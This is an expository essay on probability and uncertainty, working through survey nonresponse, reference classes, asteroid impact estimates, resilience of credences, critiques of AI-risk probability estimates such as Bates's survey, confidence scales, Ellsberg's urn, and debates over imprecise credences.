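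Missing answers in a survey are a simple example. Pollsters ask 1,000 people whether they support a policy, and 800 respond, of whom 480 say yes. If the other 200 all oppose it, support is 48%. If they all favour it, support is 68%. Asking a million people would hardly help if a fifth of them still didn't respond, because the range would still be 20 points wide. Most pollsters would report 60%, assuming that people who don't respond are like those who do. That may well be true, but the responses can't be used to test it.

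Two Bayesians with different prior beliefs about the people who don't respond will reach different estimates within the range the data allow, however large the survey becomes. They need data from a different source, and visiting even 50 of the nonrespondents at home would help more than another million phone calls.

The interval alone shows that the policy has enough support if it needs 40% to go ahead, whatever the missing people think. If it needs 60%, the decision depends on what we assume about them.

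### The reference class problem

People who have plenty of data still have to choose a reference class, as the man who wanted to know his probability of living to 80 did. In *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that this problem affects every interpretation of probability that is useful as a guide, not only those that define probability as frequency.

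Bertrand showed that a probability based on equally likely possibilities depends on how someone lists the possibilities. Philosophers who define probability as the degree to which evidence supports a claim have to specify which evidence. A physical chance depends on the description of the set-up, since "a toss of this coin" and "a toss of this coin at this speed and spin" can have different chances.

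Hájek argued that interpreting probabilities as credences doesn't solve the reference class problem. A person who only has to be coherent can avoid the problem by choosing any credence she likes, but then she has no reason to let it guide her. If she wants her credence to follow the frequencies or chances, she has to decide which ones. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) agrees, and argues that the real task is to understand which objective considerations should constrain credences.

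Hájek concluded that probabilities are fundamentally conditional. A man has one probability of surviving to 80 given that he is a man and another given that he doesn't smoke, and neither is *the* probability. This removes the puzzle about which one is real, but anyone making a decision still has to choose one.

The choice of reference class matters much more for some forecasts than for others. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by about 20% with the choice of past data, which insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder, and they quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro. That could be treated as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, and these classes need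 not have similar frequencies.

If two models give different probabilities for thousands of patients, a hospital can pool the patients on whom they disagree and check which model's probabilities were closer to the actual outcomes. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem in this way, though they can't solve it for a single individual. A forecaster with one unusual event has no such pool, so she needs another reason to think her data apply to it.

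### Why the asteroid estimate isn't a guess

Nobody has recorded an asteroid a kilometre wide hitting the Earth, but astronomers can estimate how often it happens. They multiply the number of such asteroids on orbits near the Earth's by the average chance that any one of them hits it. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of the near-Earth asteroid population, puts the number at 830, give or take 60. Each has, on average, roughly a 0.2% chance of hitting the Earth in a million years. This gives about 1.6 impacts per million years, or one every 640,000 years on the model's preferred figures. The long-run average chance of an impact in a single century is about 1 in 6,400.

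Evidence about the number of asteroids accumulates quickly. Suppose one astronomer thinks the catalogue contains 90% of them and another thinks it contains 10%. Of the next ten asteroids a telescope detects, nine are already in the catalogue. If catalogued and uncatalogued asteroids are equally easy to detect, each of the nine has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of the first astronomer, and the new one has a ratio of 1/9. Multiplied together, these give 9⁸, or about 43 million to 1. Real surveys detect some asteroids more easily than others, and astronomers have to correct for this, but one night of observations can still outweigh a large difference in priors.

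The chance that an asteroid hits the Earth comes from orbital mechanics. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, generated five million simulated asteroids over 140 metres wide, with orbits like those of the real population, and calculated their paths over 150 years. Three hit the Earth, a chance of 4 in a billion per asteroid per year. With an estimated 22,800 real asteroids of this size, that means one impact about every 11,000 years. *NEOMOD 3* puts the interval at about 20,000 years.

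Nugent and colleagues give a rough range by considering two or four hits instead of three, but three hits are a small sample, compatible at 95% confidence with a true average from about 0.6 to 8.8. Their simulation alone would leave the rate uncertain by a factor of about 14. The result is more convincing alongside the earlier estimates they collected. Of the eight estimates in their table, made between 1941 and 2025, seven lie between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per year. Ernst Öpik's 1958 estimate falls within the range that *NEOMOD 3* gives, although astronomers knew of very few such asteroids at the time.

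When experts still disagree, they can usually find out why. *Apophis source population and Earth encounter frequency of Apophis-like bodies* (2026) estimates how often an asteroid over 420 metres wide passes as close to the Earth as the asteroid Apophis will in 2029. It gives one pass every 4,620 years, compared with one every 7,500 in a 2021 study. The paper traces the difference to particular inputs, such as the earlier study's 10% smaller asteroid population and its different treatment of the Earth's gravity.

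Narayanan and Kapoor accept asteroids as an exception to their argument against existential risk estimates, but their explanation relies on extrapolation from thousands of small impacts, which would be unreliable by itself. According to *NEOMOD 3*, asteroids over 10 metres wide hit the Earth about every 40 years and those over 100 metres about every 14,000 years, or some 340 times less often. If another tenfold increase in width reduced the frequency by the same factor, impacts by kilometre-sized asteroids would be 4.7 million years apart, about seven times the interval astronomers get from the large asteroids themselves.

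The records of small impacts also conflict with the telescope surveys. Fireball observations imply that 10-metre objects arrive about every ten years, four times as often as *NEOMOD 3* predicts. *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II* (2026) reports a roughly tenfold discrepancy at this size and calls the reasons unresolved. *Decameter-sized Earth impactors* (2025) found no signs that asteroids had recently broken up during close passes by planets, which could have produced extra small objects. So the probability of a large impact is better known than the frequency of small ones, even though people have seen only the small ones. Craters on the Moon provide a separate check, and the rate of crater formation that *NEOMOD 3* predicts lies roughly between two older estimates based on crater counts.

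Astronomers can estimate a particular asteroid's impact probability from its own orbit instead of using the population average. Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026) describes the first formal warning that the International Asteroid Warning Network sent to the United Nations. The estimated probability rose to about 3% in February 2025 before further observations reduced it to almost nothing.

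Such a rise and fall is normal. Suppose early observations show that an asteroid will cross the Earth's path somewhere along a line a million kilometres long. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the probability of a hit is about 1.3%. If better measurements halve the line and the Earth is still on it, the probability doubles to about 2.5%. Eventually the line shrinks until it either misses the Earth or lies entirely on it. The asteroid's orbit hardly changes, and almost all of the uncertainty comes from measurement. Nugent and colleagues note that no asteroid in the catalogue has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth, which removes between 38% and 55% of the estimated risk from asteroids over 140 metres.

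Astronomers know much less about what a large impact would do to people. Nugent and colleagues explain that researchers have little data on global effects, such as dust blocking out the sun, and have to rely on evidence from ancient impacts, volcanic eruptions and nuclear tests. The probability that a kilometre-sized asteroid hits the Earth is well supported, but the probability that an impact ends civilisation also depends on how societies would cope, which orbital mechanics can't predict.

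A probability can be more than a guess even when the event is unprecedented. Rival estimates of the rate of large asteroid impacts imply different results for observations that astronomers make every night, so those observations can correct a bad prior long before any impact. A probability is closer to a guess when every available observation is about equally probable under the rival estimates. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that this is true of catastrophe from AI.

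## How much evidence stands behind a number

One coin has never been tossed, and its owner considers every bias from 0% to 100% heads equally likely. A second coin has been tossed 1,000 times and landed heads 500 times. Laplace's rule of succession gives a 50% credence in heads on the next toss of either coin. If each coin then lands heads three times in a row, the credence rises to (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%, for the first coin and to (503 + 1)/(1,003 + 2), or about 50.1%, for the second. Someone who had been told only that both credences were 50% could not have predicted this difference.

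### Weight of evidence

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), Keynes gave the name "weight" to the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability. New evidence can make a claim more or less probable, but he thought it always adds weight. If someone hears a forecast of calm weather, her credence in wind tomorrow falls while the weight of her evidence rises. Peirce had made a similar point about a bag of beans. Half the beans in a sample may be red whether the sample contains two beans or 1,000, but the larger sample is a much better basis for judging the whole bag. (Statisticians also use "weight of evidence" for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is a different quantity.)

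Popper objected to treating probabilities as degrees of belief by raising what he called the paradox of ideal evidence. A person who knows nothing about a coin has a credence of 50% in heads. She then learns that it landed heads in 1,500 of 3,000 tosses, and her credence is still 50%. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, separates two problems. On the usual definition, evidence is relevant to a claim only if it changes the claim's probability, so the 3,000 tosses would be irrelevant to how the coin will land. And if a credence is meant to represent a person's evidence, the same 50% represents both no evidence and a great deal of it.

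Popper was right about the single number, but the tosses do change her other credences. If she started out considering every bias equally likely, they change like this:

| Claim | Before the report | After it |
|---|---|---|
| The next toss lands heads | 50% | 50% |
| The next two tosses both land heads | 33% | 25% |
| The coin's long-run frequency of heads is between 47% and 53% | 6% | 99.9% |

Peden prefers an answer that the philosopher Henry Kyburg proposed in 1961. Kyburg replaces the single probability with a range and measures the weight of evidence as 1 minus the width of the range. If the report narrows her range from 0–100% to 47–53%, the weight rises from 0 to 0.94.

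Keynes's assumption that weight never falls is doubtful on this measure. Peden repeats an example from the philosopher Brian Weatherson about a poker player who wonders whether her opponent Lydia has a straight flush. Before she looks at Lydia, the probability is 40 in 2,598,960, or about 1 in 65,000. Then she notices Lydia's expression and tone of voice, and remembers how Lydia has bluffed before. She now has more relevant evidence but much less idea what number to give. Keynes could correctly reply that the amount of evidence has still grown, but a listener may care more that the player's number has become less settled.

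### Resilience

In the 1970s the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed measuring how settled a credence is by how far new information could move it. He called this resilience. For a claim H and a stated set of possible findings E,

resilience = 1 − the largest value of |P(H | E) − P(H)|

Three tosses could move the untested coin's 50% by at most 30 percentage points, so its resilience to the results of those tosses is 0.7. The tested coin's resilience to three tosses is 0.9985. James Joyce connected resilience with weight in 2005. He argued that as evidence accumulates, a person's credences usually concentrate on a narrow range of possible chances, which makes her credence in the event more stable.

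The largest possible movement may be very unlikely, so the average movement is often more useful. For the untested coin, the four possible numbers of heads in three tosses are equally likely and lead to credences of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, so the average movement from 50% is 20 points. For the tested coin, it is less than a tenth of a point. Each owner could state the expected movement along with the credence, for example "50%, and I expect three tosses to move me by about 20 points".

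The forecaster has to specify the inquiry because a credence can be resilient to one kind of evidence and not to another. In Young's example of the two lamps, the observer's credence would stay at 50% however long they watched the left lamp, but would change within a minute of watching the right lamp.

Resilience is also an imperfect sign of weight. Someone who is certain for no good reason that an untested coin is fair will stay at 50% after three heads, just like the owner of the tested coin. A well-supported number can also be unstable, as with the 3% impact probability for asteroid 2024 YR4, which astronomers expected to change substantially with further observations.

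### Why expected changes cancel out

A coherent person can expect her credence to move a long way, but the upward and downward movements must cancel out on average. This follows from the laws of probability. If she is about to learn whether E is true, then

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

A forecaster's present credence equals the average of her possible future credences. If that average were higher, she would already have reason to raise her credence.

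In an essay about AI risk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains that a person can reasonably predict the direction of her next change of mind, although people sometimes conclude otherwise. Suppose someone is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election and is about to read the result. She will almost certainly become one percentage point more confident, but there is a 1% chance that her confidence will fall by 99 points, so her expected change is zero.

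The same rule implies that a person should give at most a 1/x probability to her credence ever rising to x times its present value. Otherwise, those cases alone would raise her average future credence above her present one. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 1% probability should therefore think it at most 10% likely that her credence will ever reach 10%.

In 2021 Carlsmith estimated a 5% probability of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070, and a 65% probability that the relevant kind of AI system would exist by then. Together these imply a risk of about 8% if such systems exist. He soon realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that when he saw one, and he more than doubled his estimate. If he trusted that future reaction, his 5% was inconsistent with what he already expected. Whether he trusted it matters, because someone with a fear of flying knows that a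 crash will seem more likely once she is on the plane, but has no reason to raise her estimate beforehand.

Carlsmith also describes an imaginary conversation in which someone demands the probability that the next president will be a potato. The other person says one in 10⁵⁰, then changes it to one in 10⁴⁰. By the rule above, she should have given that change a probability of at most one in ten billion. He thinks it would be silly to accuse her of bad updating, since she never had worked-out beliefs about potatoes for the first number to summarise. We can tell the number was a guess because it changed enormously without any new evidence.

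### What repeated revisions show

A coherent person may expect to grow more worried about something that probably won't happen. In an example Carlsmith credits to the AI researcher Katja Grace, a passenger on a riverboat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill her, so her credence in dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. She therefore thinks there is an 80% chance that she will see no sign and become more worried. But seeing no sign should raise her credence in dying only to 10%, so it can't explain a jump to 50%.

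Several revisions in the same direction are harder to interpret, because they can easily come from luck rather than from updating too slowly. Suppose a forecaster moves from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and finally 100% as an event approaches and then happens. If each ten-point step was as likely to go down as up, the probability of five steps in the same direction was 1 in 16. Runs are even more common when one direction is more likely than the other. For example, a person who gives a 10% probability to a major earthquake within ten years, and expects no warning, should lower her credence slightly after almost every quiet month.

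A longer record can show whether she reacts too slowly. In 2021 the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin described a test based on the size of revisions. For a coherent forecaster, the sum of the squared revisions should equal, on average, the fall in p(1 − p), the Brier score she expects when her credence is p. In the example, five steps of 0.1 give a total of 0.05, while p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0. One such mismatch means little, but the same pattern on dozens of unrelated questions would be good evidence that she underreacts to news. When many forecasters move their dates for transformative AI earlier at the same time, they are usually reacting to the same developments, so their revisions are closer to one record than to many.

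Someone who discovers that she has updated too slowly should correct her estimate at once. Carlsmith warns against keeping an old estimate to look consistent, because it may have been wrong. He also warns against the opposite mistake, extrapolating a trend all the way to certainty.

### When a distribution collapses to its mean

People sometimes express doubt about a probability by putting probabilities on it. Suppose one adviser is sure that a project has a 10% risk of disaster. A second adviser thinks the risk is either 1% or 19%, depending on a fact about the design that she doesn't know, and considers the two equally likely. Her overall credence in disaster is

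0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 19% = 10%

Both advisers should pay up to $10 for a ticket worth $100 if disaster strikes. For a single bet on the outcome, only the mean of the distribution matters, however wide the distribution is.

The spread matters when someone can learn more before deciding. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 million and preventing it costs $5 million. On present information, both advisers recommend the precaution. If the second adviser can first find out which risk is the true one, half the time she will find it is the lower one, skip the precaution and accept an expected loss of $1 million. The other half, she will pay the $5 million. Her average cost falls from $5 million to $3 million, so the information is worth $2 million to her and nothing to the first adviser.

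The spread also affects bets on several outcomes that depend on the same unknown fact, such as 1,000 tosses of the coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time.

### Bates's argument for a 1.6% risk

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), the health economist Alex Bates argued that forecasters had overestimated the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI because they neglected this kind of spread. He asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to give probabilities for six steps on the way to catastrophe, each assuming the earlier steps had happened. Multiplying the typical answers gave 18.7%. He then built 5,000 artificial estimates by taking the answer for each step from a randomly chosen respondent and multiplying the six answers. Because a probability can't exceed 100%, a single very low answer makes the whole product low, however high the others are. Just over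 half of the artificial estimates were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher.

Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, one converts each of n estimates to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. The ordinary mean of the same estimates is 9.7%.

If the estimates describe worlds we might live in, as Bates says they do, the ordinary mean is the right summary for a bet. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin and a second coin that lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. The probability of two heads is either 1% or 49%, and the mean is 25%. This is correct because each coin has a 50% probability of heads overall. The geometric mean of the odds gives only 9%, so anyone who used it would be willing to sell a $100 ticket on two heads for $15, losing $10 on average.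 The 1.6% is also inconsistent with Bates's own distribution. If there is a 5% chance that the risk is at least 50%, the mean must be at least 2.5%.

The geometric mean of odds is better suited to combining different people's forecasts of the same event, and it has performed well in some large comparisons of methods for doing this. Bates's defenders can argue that survey answers are forecasts. But if so, the 5,000 estimates are combinations of opinions, and their spread doesn't show how likely a low-risk world is.

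Mixing the respondents' answers causes a separate problem. If one person gives 10% to each of the six steps and another gives 99%, their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. Picking each step's answer at random from either person lowers the mean to 2.6%. Mixing is reasonable only if each person's answers to the different steps are unrelated. A respondent who thinks AI will be easy to control may be optimistic about several steps for the same reason. Bates admitted that the method is very sensitive to such correlations, though he found only modest ones in his survey. When he multiplied each person's own six answers instead, the ordinary mean was 17.3% and the geometric figure 2.3%. Missing answers may explain part of the gap.

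*What are the odds?* (2025) raises the same issue about models in which several layers of protection must all fail before AI causes a catastrophe. If four independent layers each fail 10% of the time, all four fail together once in 10,000 cases. But if one layer disappears whenever another does, there may be only two independent layers, which would fail together once in 100 cases.

The 1.6% was also not very resilient. It rose to about 7% when Bates, at a reader's suggestion, left out the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question. His more general advice still holds despite these objections. If the risk could be either very low or very high, it is worth a lot of money to find out which, and people should plan for both cases rather than for the average. But his survey can't establish that the risk is probably low, since 42 people's disagreements are weak evidence about AI.

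### Reporting likelihood and confidence separately

Some institutions use a second scale to rate the evidence behind a probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. It also rates its confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on the quality and amount of evidence and on how well different lines of evidence agree. It generally uses the likelihood terms only when confidence is high. For example, the panel's 2021 report warned with low confidence that sea level could rise by nearly two metres by 2100 if emissions are very high, because scientists don't understand the collapse of ice sheets well enough to rule out such a rise.

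*ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, defines seven bands of likelihood for American intelligence analysts, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). It tells them not to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. The CIA did so anyway in January 2025, when it judged with low confidence that COVID-19 was more likely to have come from research than from nature. A reader could take "low confidence" to mean that the probability was barely above 50%, or that the evidence was weak whatever the probability.

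Researchers at the National Intelligence University report that senior officials have asked the meaning of statements that combine a probability with a confidence level. The guidance they reviewed based confidence mainly on source quality, but some of it also included the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. "Low confidence" can therefore describe several problems, and a reader can't tell from the label which one applies or how much the probability might change. ODNI's directive more helpfully requires analysts to identify, where appropriate, indicators that would change how uncertain they are.

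Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, proposes stating an estimate's resilience in numbers. A forecaster whose best guess is 0.37 should say 0.37 and add, for example, that another hour's thought would probably move her estimate up or down by a factor of two. Saying "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely" instead would discard information.

The amount of information lost by rounding depends on the number. If 0.37 is the right credence, saying 0.4 worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0009. Rounding a 0.4% risk to zero can matter far more to someone deciding whether to insure against it. Exact figures can also mislead people, since a stranger who hears "a 12.4% chance of famine" will probably assume the speaker is an expert. Lewis's addition reduces this danger, but only if people repeat it with the number.

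A forecaster's expectations about how her credence will change must also be coherent. If she expects to either double or halve it, halving must be twice as likely as doubling. For example, if a credence of 10% will become either 20% or 5%, those outcomes need probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, because 1/3 × 20% + 2/3 × 5% = 10%.

Others can check a statement of resilience before the event, which they can't do with the probability itself. Someone who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 10%, and expects a month of studying the arguments to change that number by a factor of two, can spend the month studying and report how much it changed. If many people make the same prediction and their numbers typically change by a factor of ten, they overstated how settled those numbers were. The check can't show that their new numbers are accurate, and a stubborn forecaster could pass it by predicting that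 nothing will change her mind.

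## Single probabilities, ranges of probabilities and declining to give a number

Suppose someone can bet on an untested coin or on a coin that has landed heads in half of many past tosses. Either bet pays $100 if the coin lands heads. Her credence in heads is 50% for both coins, so the bets have the same expected value. Many people would still choose the tested coin. That choice alone is compatible with a credence of 50% for both, since someone who values the bets equally still has to pick one. But in 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a pair of choices that many people make and that no credences can explain.

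### Ellsberg's urn

An urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in a proportion that the player doesn't know. Someone will draw one marble at random. The player first chooses between bets 1 and 2, then between bets 3 and 4.

| Bet | Wins $100 if the marble is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | 1/3 |
| 2 | blue | between 0 and 2/3 |
| 3 | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
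| 4 | blue or yellow | 2/3 |

People commonly prefer bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to bet 3, so that they know their chance of winning each time. Let r, b and y be such a player's credences in red, blue and yellow. If she maximises expected value, preferring bet 1 means r > b. Preferring bet 4 means b + y > r + y, so b > r. These can't both be true, so no single set of probabilities fits her choices.

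Her choices also conflict with one of Savage's axioms, which says that an outcome shared by two options shouldn't affect the choice between them. Bets 1 and 2 both lose if the marble is yellow. Changing both so that yellow wins turns bet 1 into bet 3 and bet 2 into bet 4. A player who prefers bet 1 to bet 2 should therefore also prefer bet 3 to bet 4.

Savage thought of his axioms as rules a sensible person would want to follow on reflection. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, replied that many reasonable people don't want to follow them here, but that their behaviour is still "deliberate and orderly". He thought they act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply. For example, suppose a player's best estimate is that blue and yellow are equally common, but she gives that estimate a weight of 3/4 and the worst mix for each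 bet a weight of 1/4. Bet 2 is then worth 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/4 of the prize, less than the 1/3 for bet 1. Bet 3 is worth 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 7/12, less than the 2/3 for bet 4.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a less radical explanation. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people are applying a habit from ordinary life, where whoever offers a bet may have rigged it. A player who suspects that blue marbles will be rare if she bets on blue, and common if she bets against it, can have precise credences and still choose bets 1 and 4. The pattern may also be weaker than textbooks suggest. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for the proportion of red balls at which people were indifferent between bets with known and unknown chances. The assumption that people treat the unknown colours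 as equally likely predicted their choices better than rival theories did, and the dislike of unknown chances was only a secondary effect.

### Credences with more than one value

An imprecise credence is a belief state represented by a set of probabilities instead of one. In Ellsberg's urn, the player's credence in red is exactly 1/3 and her credence in blue ranges from 0 to 2/3. Philosophers often picture the set as a committee in which each member has a precise credence in every proposition. For the urn, one member thinks there are no blue marbles, another thinks there are 60, and all agree that blue and yellow together make up 2/3 of the marbles. Separate ranges for blue and yellow would not show this agreement.

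Suppose a person's credence in some claim runs from 10% to 80%. She will pay less than $10 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and she will sell one for more than $80. At $40, some probabilities in her range favor buying and others favor selling, so she may refuse to do either. A person with a single probability can't justify refusing both on grounds of expected value, because if buying at some price is a bad deal for her, selling at that price is a good one.

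Being undecided in this way differs from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two bets will take whichever one has a dollar added to its prize. An undecided person may stay undecided, because some of the probabilities in her range may still favor the other bet.

The philosopher James Joyce argued in 2010 that sparse evidence calls for a range of probabilities. He held that credences should reflect evidence, so a person who adopts just one probability when her evidence is compatible with many is adding information she doesn't have. For example, if she considers every bias of an untested coin equally likely, she commits herself to many exact probabilities besides the 50% for heads. She must consider all 101 possible totals of heads in the next 100 tosses equally likely, so her credence in fewer than 17 heads must be 17/101, which is very slightly higher than the probability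 of rolling a six with a fair die. Joyce thought that nothing in her evidence could justify such a precise comparison, and that she should keep every probability the evidence doesn't exclude.

Defenders of single probabilities can reply that resilience already distinguishes the tested coin from the untested one. It does, but it gives no reason to prefer the tested coin for a single bet, and many people want to justify that preference. Defenders can also ask why the range should stop at exactly 10% and 80%, since two exact endpoints look as arbitrary as a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that any model of belief simplifies, and that people should make the model only as complicated as their purpose requires. That is reasonable, but a single number may then be enough for someone whose purpose is to place a bet.

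### Elga's two bets

The best-known argument against ranges concerns what people with imprecise credences would do. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How probable is it that the next object will be toothpaste? He grants that a range such as 10% to 80% seems much more natural than any single number. He then supposes that someone has this range for a claim H and will be offered two bets, one immediately after the other:

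| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

She knows in advance that both bets are coming, she cares only about money, and her opinion about H won't change in between.

If she had a single probability p for H, bet A would be worth 15 − 25p dollars to her, which is positive when p is below 60%. Bet B would be worth 25p − 10 dollars, which is positive when p is above 40%. Every probability is either below 60% or above 40%, so she would always want at least one of the bets. If she instead has a range from 10% to 80%, bet A is worth anything from −$5 to $12.50 and bet B anything from −$7.50 to $10. Each bet has a positive value at some probabilities in her range and a negative value at others, so it seems that she may refuse A and then refuse B.

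Elga's argument runs as follows:

1. A perfectly rational person in this position takes at least one bet, because taking neither leaves her $5 worse off than taking both, whether or not H is true.
2. If imprecise credences can be perfectly rational, there must be an acceptable rule for choosing with them.
3. Permissive rules let her refuse any bet that divides her committee. They therefore let her refuse both bets, which contradicts the first premise.
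4. Strict rules turn her range into a single number. If she uses the midpoint, she must value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, and it is hard to see why evidence too vague to support a credence of 45% would support a price of $45.
5. The remaining rules make her decision about bet B depend on what she did about bet A, and none of them is acceptable.
6. So perfectly rational people have single probabilities.

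The fifth premise needs the most support. Under one rule, refusing bet A narrows her range to between 60% and 80%, after which she will want bet B. But by the same logic, a person who is unsure about the weather and puts on a raincoat would have to become more confident of rain, though her choice of coat is no evidence about the weather. Under a second rule, when she refuses A she should plan to accept B and then stick to that plan. Under a third, she may refuse either bet but not both. Elga objects to the second and third rules because bet B has the same possible payoffs whether or not she was offered bet A earlier. If she cares only about money, rationality can't require her to take B in one case and allow her to refuse it in the other.

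### Replies to Elga

Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the rule of choosing the option whose lowest expected value across the committee is highest. Elga had counted it among the permissive rules, claiming that it can allow a person to refuse both bets. But a person who follows this rule can look ahead. If she refuses bet A, she knows she will also refuse bet B, because its lowest expected value is −$7.50, and she will end with nothing. If she accepts bet A, she knows she will also accept bet B, because the two together guarantee $5, while the lowest expected value of bet A alone is −$5. Since $5 is better than nothing, she accepts both. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded that this rule escapes his criticisms, but added that it has the strange consequence of sometimes requiring people to pay to avoid relevant information.

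Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that the assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong, and that a rule can be legitimate even if it permits refusing both bets. They also point out that a similar argument would imply that a rational person must be able to rank all her options. Suppose someone can't rank a career in music against one in law, even after a small rise in the musician's pay. She may swap the better-paid music job for the law job, and later swap the law job for the original music job. Each swap seems permissible, but together they leave her with the same job at slightly lower pay. Few people would conclude from this that a rational person must be able to rank all careers.

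Moss (2015), in *Credal Dilemmas*, makes a related comparison with moral dilemmas and defends permissive rules for both. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that imprecise credences avoid the objection if they are a kind of vagueness, like that of "tall". On one common account of vagueness, a statement is definitely true if it is true however we make the vague term precise. On every precise credence, she should take at least one of the two bets. It is therefore definitely true that she should take at least one, though it isn't definitely true of either bet that she should take it.

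Given the concession, the argument no longer shows that imprecise credences are irrational. It does show that a person who uses them has to plan ahead or accept some avoidable losses. Like the Dutch book argument, it wouldn't have established which number to adopt even if it had succeeded completely. Elga stresses that his conclusion allows two people with the same evidence to have different credences.

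Ranges also can't be scored as well as single probabilities. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) uses a theorem showing that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities. Roughly, a rule has to give a range one penalty if the event happens and another if it doesn't. If these penalties are so low that no single probability matches them, someone with a precise credence would expect a better score by announcing the range. Otherwise, some single probability scores at least as well as the range whatever happens, so someone with an imprecise credence has no incentive to report it. A forecaster can also avoid ever being wrong by announcing 0% to 100% for everything.

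### Evidence that widens a range

Learning something can turn a precise credence into an imprecise one, which philosophers call dilation. Roger White gave an example in 2010. A friend knows whether some obscure claim is true. He writes "true" on one side of a fair coin and "false" on the other, with the correct answer on the heads side. He then paints over the markings that distinguish heads from tails and tosses the coin in front of a player who knows all this but has no idea whether the claim is true.

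Before the toss, her credence in heads is exactly 50%. If the coin lands with "true" facing up, it has landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so her credence in heads must now equal her credence in the claim. If her credence in the claim runs from 10% to 80%, so does her credence in heads. If "false" lands facing up instead, her credence in heads runs from 20% to 90%. If her credence in the claim runs from 0% to 100%, her credence in heads will too, whichever word she sees.

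White thought this was absurd. Seeing a word on a coin seems to give her no evidence about how the coin landed if she has no idea whether the word is correct. She also knows in advance that she will end with the full range, and a coherent person's present credence should equal the average of her expected future credences. Defenders reply that each member of her committee obeys this rule. A member who gives the claim 80% will have a credence in heads of 80% after seeing "true" and 20% after seeing "false", which averages 50%. The members disagree only about which word is evidence for heads. Defenders conclude that the word is relevant, but she doesn't know enough to say whether it favors heads or tails.

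This defence explains why her range widens, but it doesn't remove the practical disadvantage. Suppose she can buy a ticket for $40 that pays $100 if the coin landed heads. Before she looks at the coin, the ticket has an expected profit of $10. After she looks, her range is 0% to 100%, so the lowest expected value of buying is a loss of $40, and she shouldn't buy under the rule that Sahlin and Weirich defend. Since she can foresee this, she should pay up to $10 to avoid looking.

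Dilation also complicates the proposal to measure the weight of evidence by how narrow the range of probabilities is. In the coin example, the person's credence in heads began as a single number because the coin was symmetrical, and it widened into a range after she learned something.

### Ranges that never narrow

A person who starts with the widest possible range can find that no amount of evidence narrows it, which philosophers call inertia. Suppose her committee includes every credence strictly between 0% and 100% in some claim, and she then sees the ten strong pieces of evidence described earlier, which multiply each member's odds by 59,049. A member who started at about 1 in 5.8 million has reached only 1%, and members who started lower are still below 1%. Each credence between 0% and 100% still has a member who holds it, so the range is as wide as before.

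The problem disappears if she leaves out the extremes. A range from 1% to 99% becomes 99.8% to nearly 100% after the same evidence.

*Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* sets out a dilemma for people who adopted ranges because they wanted their beliefs to reflect only their evidence. If they have no evidence, they seem to have no grounds for starting their range at 1% instead of 0.0001%. But if they start with the full range, from 0% to 100%, they can never learn. The statistician Peter Walley accepted that the full range is useless in practice and recommended starting with one that is nearly as wide. This works, but a person who uses ranges must then still choose a prior of sorts, although a less specific one than a single probability.

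### Belief and plausibility

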